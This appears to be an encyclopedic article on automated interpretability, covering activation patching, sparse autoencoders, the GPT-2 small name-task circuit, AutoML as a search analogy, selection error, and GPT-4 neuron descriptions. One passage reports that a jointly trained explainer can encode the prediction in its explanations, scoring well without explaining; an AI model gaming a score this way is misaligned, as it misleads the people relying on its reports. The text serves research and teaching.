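# Automated interpretability: searching for explanations of trained models

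## What there is to explain in a trained model, and why people want to automate it

Automated interpretability uses computer programs, often language models, to find and test explanations of what a trained neural network computes. It grew out of interpretability research that people did by hand. They picked one behaviour of one model, guessed at the mechanism behind it, and tested the guess with experiments on the model's inner parts. Automation hands some or all of these steps to a search, much as automated machine learning (AutoML) searches for model settings that an engineer would otherwise choose. The model under study is the *subject model*, and the program, model or agent that proposes explanations is the *explainer*.

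Trained neural networks need explaining because nobody writes down how they work. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure. The network starts with random numbers as its *weights*, and training changes those numbers in many small steps that improve the network's predictions on the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people control how a model learns but not what it learns. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges the same about the company's own Claude models, whose problem-solving strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

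### Weights, activations, heads and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most readers would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand much of how GPT-2 small does this, and their analysis has been a test case ever since.

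GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It has 12 layers, and each layer has two parts. The 12 *attention heads* in a layer move information between tokens: at each position, a head computes how much weight to give to every position so far, and copies information mainly from those with high weight (researchers say that the head "attends" to them). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and the units in its middle are the *neurons*. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that after layer ℓ the vector at each position is

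h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + output of the heads + output of the MLP.

Weights stay the same from one sentence to the next. *Activations* are the numbers that the parts of the model compute on a particular sentence, and gradients measure how much the output would shift if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's *internals*. Because the equation is additive, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and replace only that.

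### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

One simple way to start explaining a model is to label each neuron. The label is easy to choose if a neuron is active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if raising its activation pushes the output towards blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic* and usually explain them by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can represent extra features if they share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition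 remains a hypothesis for large language models. They point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the subject model in order to pull such features apart. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary D, with a list z that records how strongly each direction is present. Training looks for the dictionary and the strengths that minimise

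‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty uses a sum of sizes rather than a count of active features because a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The dictionary typically has several times as many features as h has dimensions.

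Many of the resulting features respond to one recognisable concept, unlike neurons, and altering some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The method also has problems, which Barez and colleagues describe at length. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, up to half of the dictionary's features may almost never activate. A feature for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Two training runs on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so it is hard to regard any one dictionary as the model's true list of parts. The method also produces vectors without names, so a person or program still has to work out what each one stands for.

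### Three kinds of explanation of one sentence

Researchers use the word "explanation" for quite different products, and the Mary and John sentence shows the difference.

A *description of a component* is a verbal account of what one neuron, feature or head does. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9), it might be "copies the name it attends to into the prediction". Wang and colleagues found three such heads and named them Name Mover Heads. To test the description, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the top five resulting predictions. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The description is well supported, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to Mary and not John.

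An answer to that question is called a *circuit*, and it consists of the components that carry out a task together and the connections between them. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads in seven classes and roughly follows three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the position of the repeated name. S-Inhibition Heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

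A *formal account* is a calculation that yields the behaviour as a number. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and ran GPT-2 small on them. The logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. A formal account would derive those figures, or bounds on them, from the weights and the procedure for generating the sentences, without assuming that a sample of runs is representative. The circuit is far from such an account. It leaves out the role of the MLPs almost entirely, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

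Anyone making a calculation of this kind also has to specify which behaviour it covers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the same task is 79.7%, far below 99.3%. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since "Mary" is less likely to score above every other token in the vocabulary than above "John" alone.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment behind circuits is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 matters for the Mary and John sentence. She runs the model on it, and also on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. She then runs the original sentence again, overwrites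 the output of head 9.9 with its value from the other sentence, and lets all later computation proceed as usual. The effect of the patch is

(logit of "Mary" − logit of "John") in the normal run, minus the same difference in the patched run.

If the effect is large and positive, the head was carrying information that favoured "Mary". Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower version, path patching, which replaces the activation only along chosen connections and so separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. Patching the three Name Mover Heads on their direct path to the output sharply lowered the difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally work against the right answer. The team speculates that they help the model avoid overconfident mistakes. The team then worked backwards from the Name Mover Heads, looking at each stage for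 earlier heads that fed the ones already found.

Patching can run in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions test different things. Copying an activation from the altered sentence into the normal run tests whether it was necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The difference matters when components are redundant. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Someone who had run only that test would have concluded that the Name Mover Heads were unimportant.

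The choice of the other sentence matters too. The average activation over ordinary sentences of this type still encodes that some name occurs twice, so substituting it would leave part of the mechanism active. Wang and colleagues therefore took their replacement values from sentences with three different names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found more generally, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing the metric or the way of altering the input can change the conclusion.

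### Faithfulness

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. For circuits, Wang and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as how much of the logit difference remains after disabling every head outside the circuit. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

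A circuit can do well on this test even if it omits components that the model can use. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. The paper therefore adds a completeness test, which disables the same set of heads in the circuit and in the full model and checks that performance falls equally in both. Random sets of heads revealed no problem, but a greedy search that built up the most damaging set one head at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect under study. A program that searches for circuits and ranks them by faithfulness alone could easily select the smaller circuit.

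Researchers can also check an explanation by testing what it predicts. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of "John" instead had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

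### The labour problem

This work covered one task in a model with 144 attention heads. Its five authors mention checks that they skipped for lack of time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the largest of which has 64 heads in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They note that such analyses have typically taken substantial time and several researchers. Published figures for the hours involved are rare, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that, with its newer tools, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Even then, the tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

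The size of the models makes them difficult to explain by hand. Researchers have extracted millions of features from single models with sparse autoencoders. A person who spent one minute on each of a million features would need about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and would have only a list of labels, with no account of how the features interact. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which is why Wang and colleagues could only sample them in their completeness test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to work on larger models and more complicated behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, says that tracing a model's computation quickly becomes infeasible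 as models grow.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) argue in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, that the main obstacles are conceptual rather than a lack of labour. In their view, researchers do not yet know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take, and faster labelling would not settle either question.

### From lists of concepts to language models

Early studies of modern networks were largely manual. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues inspected individual neurons in networks trained on text and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, introduced a procedure for labelling neurons in vision models. It uses images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept on a fixed list. For each neuron, it finds the regions where the neuron is strongly active and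 assigns the concept whose marked regions overlap best with them. The labels are quick and easy to check, but the procedure can't return a concept that is missing from the list, and it works best for neurons that respond to one thing.

MILAN, from Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, removed the list and produced free text. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it chooses: it looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions that activate the neuron, that is, the highest value of

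log p(description | regions) − log p(description).

The subtraction keeps the method from favouring phrases that would suit almost any picture. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4, as the explainer, and had it write short descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Programs that search for circuits appeared the same year.

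## Explanation as a search problem, and the comparison with automated machine learning

MILAN and the circuit-finding programs of 2023 generate candidate explanations, score each one and keep the best. Engineers had already spent a decade searching for machine-learning models in the same way, a practice called automated machine learning (AutoML). Anyone who wants to automate interpretability can therefore use AutoML's exact definitions and learn from its long record of measured mistakes. However, some of the conditions that make AutoML work are missing when the candidates are explanations.

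### The three parts of AutoML

AutoML takes over choices from engineers, such as which learning algorithm to use and how to arrange a network's layers. In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) survey programs that design neural networks and divide each program into three parts. The same division fits AutoML in general.

The *search space* is the set of candidates the program can return. For a simple network, it might cover the number of layers, the operation in each layer and the number of units. A narrow space makes the search easier but also builds in the designer's bias, because the program can't find a design that the space leaves out. The *search strategy* determines which candidate to try next. Random search is the simplest strategy. Evolutionary algorithms make small changes to good candidates, and Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results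 so far and uses it to pick the next trial. The *performance estimate* is the number used to rank the candidates. Usually the program trains each candidate on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on another part, the validation data. This can take a lot of computation. One search from 2017 used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks.

The choice of search space often matters more than the choice of strategy. In one comparison reported by Elsken and colleagues, evolution and reinforcement learning reached an error of about 3.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while random search reached about 4%. A strategy can also fail outside the space it was designed for. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, cite a well-known method whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.24% to 39.77%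 when it searched a different space. Their own system uses a language model to search for the architecture, training settings and mixture of training data together.

### Auto-WEKA and its formula

WEKA is a free collection of machine-learning programs. Its users have to choose an algorithm and also set its *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training doesn't learn, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, proposed to make both choices in one search. They called this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. In slightly simplified notation, it is

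A′, λ′ ∈ argmin { (1/k) Σᵢ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ) : A ∈ 𝒜, λ ∈ Λ(A) }.

Here 𝒜 is the set of available learning algorithms, and A is one of them. Λ(A) is the set of hyperparameter settings that A accepts, and λ is one such setting (unrelated to the λ in the formula for sparse autoencoders). Λ depends on A because algorithms have different hyperparameters. Maximum tree depth, for example, does not apply to a neural network. The program splits the data k times, and Tᵢ and Vᵢ are the training and validation parts of the i-th split. The loss L is the share of cases in Vᵢ that A gets wrong after training on Tᵢ with settings λ. Σᵢ adds up the losses over all k splits, and dividing by k gives their average. "Argmin" stands for the choices that make this average smallest, and ∈ allows for ties. A′ and λ′ are the algorithm and settings that the search should return.

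Auto-WEKA's space had 39 classification algorithms and 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each hyperparameter, there are more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, so the program can try only a tiny fraction. Auto-WEKA fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of untried combinations, then picks the one with the largest expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average of max(c_min − c, 0), where c_min is the lowest loss so far and c is the uncertain loss of the new combination. The program trains that combination, updates the model with the result and repeats until the time is up. On 20 of 21 data sets, Auto-WEKA reached a lower validation error than a random search that used more than three times as much computing time.

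### The same problem for explanations

The parallel problem takes a trained model as given and searches for the best account of it:

E′ ∈ argmax { (1/n) Σᵢ S(E, M, xᵢ) − β C(E) : E ∈ 𝓔 }.

M is the fixed subject model. 𝓔 is the set of candidate explanations, E is one of them, and E′ is the one the search should return. The program tests each explanation on the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and S(E, M, xᵢ) scores how well E accounts for what M does on input xᵢ. C(E) measures the complexity of the explanation, for instance as a number of words or components, and β ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of complexity. The formula takes a maximum, while CASH takes a minimum, only because it uses a score, for which higher is better, instead of a loss.

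The search for a circuit behind GPT-2 small's handling of names shows how the parts correspond.

| Part | Auto-WEKA | Search for a circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | A data set | The subject model and a set of sentences |
| Candidate | A learning algorithm with its settings | A subset of the 144 attention heads |
| Size of the search space | More than 10⁴⁷ | 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³ |
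| Search strategy | Bayesian optimisation | For example, removing one head at a time |
| Estimate | Average error on validation data | Share of the logit difference that the circuit keeps |
| Penalty | None | Number of heads |

Researchers have used several versions of this formula. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) follows it closely to pick out the sentences of a text that explain a classifier's decision. The program runs the classifier once on the selected sentences alone and once on the remaining ones. The reward is how often the selected sentences reproduce the original decision, minus how often the remaining ones do, minus a penalty if the selection is longer or shorter than a target. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) maximises the classifier's expected confidence given only part of the input, and can limit the size of that part instead of using a penalty.

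A search can also fix the faithfulness and minimise the complexity. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) does this for formulas that a program has fitted to data. One language model describes the formula in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the formula from this description alone. The descriptions have five levels of detail, from a single sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term. The system starts at the first level and compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. If they differ on any input by more than a small tolerance, it moves to the next level. The search succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, typically at the second level, which names each term and the direction of its effect. Directions alone could not determine a formula's coefficients so precisely, so many of the successful descriptions presumably quoted numbers from the formula.

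Keeping the parts separate also helps to diagnose a poor result. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) studies searches that describe a vision neuron by a logical combination of concepts, such as "flower and not dining room, or ball pit". As in Network Dissection, the score is an overlap of image regions, from 0 to 1. Most such searches use *beam search*, which extends a few of the best partial descriptions at each step and can't undo early choices. The paper compares beam search with a slower search guaranteed to find the best description in the space. For one group of neurons on which the two disagreed, the guaranteed search raised the overlap only from 0.073 to 0.077. A better search strategy could barely raise the scores of these neurons, because no description in the space matched them well.

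### Four meanings of similar words

Papers on "explainable AutoML" or "automated explanation" pursue at least four different aims.

Some papers explain what an AutoML system did. A user of Auto-WEKA may want to know why it returned a random forest, and *XAutoML* (2022) presents a visual tool for inspecting such results. *Explaining AutoClustering* (2026) points out that the things to explain here are decisions about a pipeline, such as the choice of algorithm, rather than single predictions. In *Position*, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) distinguish understanding these decisions from understanding the final model, which is often what a domain expert cares about. Hu and colleagues trained a version of their searcher to write reasons for each choice. The training rewarded it for picking the best candidate and using the right format, but not for giving reasons that matched its computation,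 so the written reasons are weak evidence of how it searches.

Other work restricts AutoML to models that people can read, such as decision trees and short lists of rules. Freitas, in *Automated Machine Learning for Studying the Trade-off Between Predictive Accuracy and Interpretability*, ran Auto-WEKA on 16 data sets for up to 20 hours per run. The best readable model was more accurate than the best of the others on seven data sets. A user willing to give up 1% of accuracy would have chosen the readable model on ten. This is encouraging for people who have yet to build a model, but it doesn't help explain a large network that already exists.

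A program can also choose an explanation method. Many standard methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and a system such as AutoXAI searches over these methods and their settings.

Automated interpretability, as defined by the formula above, searches for the explanation itself. Its candidates are claims about one trained model, such as "this neuron responds to flowers" or "these 26 heads perform the task". These claims can be false, whereas a learning algorithm or an explanation method can only be more or less useful.

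### What the score measures

A bank that wants a credit model with few errors on future applicants can count the model's errors on past applicants who were left out of the training data. An AutoML search that minimises those errors is optimising an estimate of the accuracy the bank wants, though future applicants may differ from past ones. The bank probably wants other things too. Lindauer and colleagues criticise AutoML for concentrating on predictive performance when users also care about fairness and robustness, which are hard to put into a single number in advance.

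An explanation's score is a proxy for whether the explanation is true of the model's computation and whether it helps a person understand the model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes how an explanation can score well without being true. When researchers train an explainer together with the model that uses its explanations, the explainer often learns to encode the prediction in them. Suppose an explainer has to select a few words or punctuation marks from a film review, and a second model must reproduce the review's verdict from that selection. The explainer could select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. If the second model learned this code, it could predict the verdict perfectly from a selection that didn't explain it.

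A score can also differ from human judgement. Haagen, Kaya and colleagues, in *AutoXplain*, searched 222 readable models for one that predicts severe bleeding in patients on anticoagulants. They ranked the models by roughly the average of predictive performance, compactness (how few features an explanation uses) and stability (whether similar patients get similar explanations). The best models of three types had the same predictive performance, so compactness and stability decided their order. The search ranked the dominance classifier second, with a score of 0.830, and the explainable boosting machine third, with 0.800. Staff at the clinic reversed that order when they rated the explanations, giving the dominance classifier an average of 0.4 and the explainable boosting machine 0.6. The researchers conclude that their measures work, and the staff did rate the winning decision tree highly.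 Apparently only eight people rated the explanations, but the reversal suggests that the search could have picked the wrong model if no decision tree had been available.

No one has tested the explanations of formulas in *Evolving Explanations* with people. For these explanations, the search measures faithfulness to the formula, whether or not the formula fits the data. On one artificial data set, 90% of the searches succeeded even though the fitted formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation. This is appropriate for interpretability, which aims to describe what a model computes, including its mistakes, but it means a high score is no evidence that the model is right about the world.

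### Comparing two candidates

Auto-WEKA can test any two classifiers on the same cases and prefer the one with fewer errors. A verbal explanation makes no predictions until a person or another model interprets it, so its score also depends on the interpreter. Mayrhuber and colleagues found that in four of five data sets, the required level of detail varied more between repeated attempts on the same formula than between different formulas. A description that failed might have passed with a better interpreter or on a second try.

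Circuits avoid this problem, because a program can disable everything outside a circuit and run what remains. But two correct explanations may differ only in their level of detail. For example, "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs once", the three-step summary of how it does so, and the circuit of 26 heads are all compatible. The formula can still rank them, but the ranking depends on β. Suppose they score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.87, with complexities of 1, 3 and 26. The one-sentence explanation ranks first if β is above 0.05, the circuit if β is below about 0.003, and the summary in between. The right β depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation, so the data can't determine it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve from greatest faithfulness to least complexity, which at least makes the choice explicit.

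AutoML can often do without an explicit penalty on complexity, because a needlessly complex classifier tends to fit chance patterns in its training data and then makes more errors on the validation data. Validation data provides no such check on explanations. A complete copy of the subject model would be perfectly faithful on every input, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model any better.

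### Selection error

Both kinds of search overstate how good the winner is. Suppose that a program writes 100 descriptions of a neuron and that each has a true score of 0.30, because it would let a reader predict the neuron's activity correctly on 30% of all inputs. The program tests every description on its own small sample, and the measured scores have a standard error of 0.10, which is about what 21 inputs would give. Some descriptions are lucky and others are not. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to score about

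0.30 + 2.51 × 0.10 ≈ 0.55.

There is a 90% chance that at least one description will appear to score above 0.50. The expected top score would be 0.45 with 10 descriptions and 0.62 with 1,000. If the program tested all the descriptions on the same inputs, their scores would share some of the same random error, and the top score would be inflated less.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in business decisions. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is too high on average, because luck helped make it the highest. Searching can still find a better candidate. If the true scores varied around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner would appear to score about 0.65 and would really score about 0.48, well above a typical candidate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's recommended correction,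 which combines each estimate with a prior belief about how the true scores vary. In this case, the correction moves the winner's score halfway back towards 0.30.

Fresh data corrects the error without any prior belief. Once the search is over, the program draws new inputs and scores only the winner on them. The winner's luck on the first inputs doesn't carry over to the new ones, so in the original example its expected score is 0.30 again. With only one candidate left to test, the program can also use a larger sample, and 2,100 inputs would reduce the standard error to 0.01. The new inputs correct the error only if they are used once. If the program scored its ten best descriptions on 21 new inputs each and reported the highest result, the expected score would be back at 0.45.

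Thornton and colleagues took this precaution and used their test data only once, after all the searches had finished. Their results on a data set of German credit applicants show why it was necessary. The better of two versions of Auto-WEKA reduced the validation error to 19.59%, compared with 22.45% for the best algorithm with default settings. On the 300 test cases, its error was 28.33%, compared with 27.33% for the default algorithm. The improvement of almost three points had disappeared, although the one-point difference on the test set amounts to only three applicants.

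Larger studies of AutoML find that selection usually does little damage. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published searches. In about 60% of the runs they could assess, the search had not discarded an earlier leading configuration that was really better than its final choice. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to find out what happens when researchers break the rule and choose settings on the test data. The scores rose significantly on all five benchmarks, but mostly by less than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the same configuration scored best on both the validation data and the test data in nearly half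 of the runs.

Searches for explanations may fare worse, because they often compare similar candidates on few inputs. The closest figures come from *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), which examines searches where a language model repeatedly rewrites instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The paper simulates the gain such a search would show if no version were truly an improvement. With 20 evaluations on 50 mathematics problems, the best version typically appeared 6.2 percentage points better, and in one simulation in twenty at least 9.8 points better.

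How much a validation score is inflated also matters more for explanations than in AutoML. Schneider and colleagues argue that the inflation is not the main concern in AutoML, because the score is used to rank candidates. But someone who reads that a description predicts 55% of a neuron's activity will use that figure to decide whether to believe the description.

Fresh data removes only the error that changes from one sample to the next. Suppose the program has unlimited inputs, so luck plays no role, but the score also rewards confident wording. All 100 descriptions still have a true value of 0.30, and the undeserved credit varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.10. The winner will again score about 0.55, and it will score the same on fresh inputs because its wording hasn't changed.

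The circuits for the names task show the same difficulty in a real model. The smaller circuit, without the backup heads, has a better score and fewer parts than the circuit of 26 heads, so it ranks higher under the formula at any value of β. Testing on more sentences of the same kind would hardly change the ranking. A different experiment, such as disabling the Name Mover Heads, is needed to show what the smaller circuit lacks.

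## Descriptions in words of neurons and features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to turn each description into predictions that a program could score. GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. The team published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons.

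### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. A program runs GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data and records how strongly each neuron activates on every token. For each neuron, it picks the five excerpts with the strongest activations. GPT-4 receives these as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.

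A *simulator*, also GPT-4, then receives the description and new excerpts without their activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. In the search formula, the candidates are short English phrases, but there is hardly any search at this stage because GPT-4 writes one description and the program keeps it.

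Suppose a neuron activates on colour words, and the simulator has to predict its activations on five tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | big | old | red | and | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Prediction from "colour words" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Prediction from "adjectives" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

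where aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. The true activations average 3.6, and so do the predictions from "colour words". The top of the fraction is 95.2 and both sums at the bottom are 99.2, so r = 95.2/99.2 ≈ 0.96. The predictions from "adjectives" average 8, and r = 36/√(99.2 × 80) ≈ 0.40. The second description is badly wrong about two of the five tokens, but it still gets some credit for ruling out "and". Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0.8 would score 0.96 as well.

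### How GPT-4's descriptions scored

Few descriptions of real neurons did as well as "colour words". OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer, had GPT-4 describe them with OpenAI's original prompt, and found a mean score of 0.12, although they used a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Atkinson and Feucht note that scores dropped sharply as the subject model grew. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain models much larger than GPT-2 XL.

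OpenAI found that revising the descriptions raised their scores. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its description, the program ran the subject model on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the description based on the resulting activations. Later agents design more complex experiments of this kind. More capable explainer models also wrote better descriptions, though GPT-4's were worse than people's.

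The format of the prompt mattered mainly for weaker explainers. The original prompt lists every token with its activation and uses about 2,340 tokens. Lee and colleagues replaced it with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which uses about 960. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose from 0.121 to 0.124, a difference within the margin of error.

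The same experiments also included neurons whose published descriptions had scored above 0.35. When GPT-4 described these neurons again with the original prompt, the mean score was only 0.23. The weaker simulator and the lack of a revision step probably explain some of the drop, but selection error would lower the mean by itself, because the neurons were chosen by a noisy score. Yet five of the researchers rated new descriptions of such neurons 4.4 out of 5 on average. A description can evidently look right to someone viewing the neuron's activations and still predict them poorly.

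Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the space of activations that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, which they held fixed. Then they repeated both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that many of the low scores came from choosing neurons as the units to explain. But the procedure chooses directions because they fit a description, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses them.

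### Testing descriptions as literal claims

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored highest (at least 0.8). They tested whether each neuron activates on everything its description covers and on nothing else.

The researchers tested whether each neuron activates on what its description covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. The neurons activated on 64% of them (the precision). To test whether the neurons activate on anything else, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activate them, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the descriptions covered those tokens. The descriptions covered 50% (the recall). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56.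 Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real descriptions carried information, but they were unreliable. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The paper explains how such a description can have a high simulation score. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. Its mistake shows only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

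1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

When q = 0.1%, the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Sampling directly from the words that the description covers would quickly reveal it, because about half of the test sentences would contain "2001".

Part of the disagreement is about which activations a description should account for. OpenAI took a score above 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A description could therefore be right about the strong activations but have poor recall because it misses the weak ones. This wouldn't explain poor precision, since a neuron described as responding to days of the week should activate on "Thursday".

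Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They ran it on the same sentence with the year 2000, then copied the activations of selected neurons into the run with 2023. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". Similar tasks covered unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

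For each task, the researchers selected the neurons whose descriptions matched the concept and had the highest scores. On most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons. Descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Simply choosing the neurons whose activations correlated most with the relevant tokens worked much better than using the descriptions on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. The researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way, which is evidence against both the descriptions and the use of neurons as the unit of explanation.

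Their last objection is that English is imprecise. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better because it would make the claims exact, although fewer people could read them.

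### Detection and fuzzing

Later systems changed both what they described and how they scored the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They collected activations over 10 million tokens, then showed Llama 3.1 70B up to 40 activating excerpts per feature and had it write a description. Each feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so most of its behaviour is a matter of whether it activates at all. The team therefore scored each description by how well it separates excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't.

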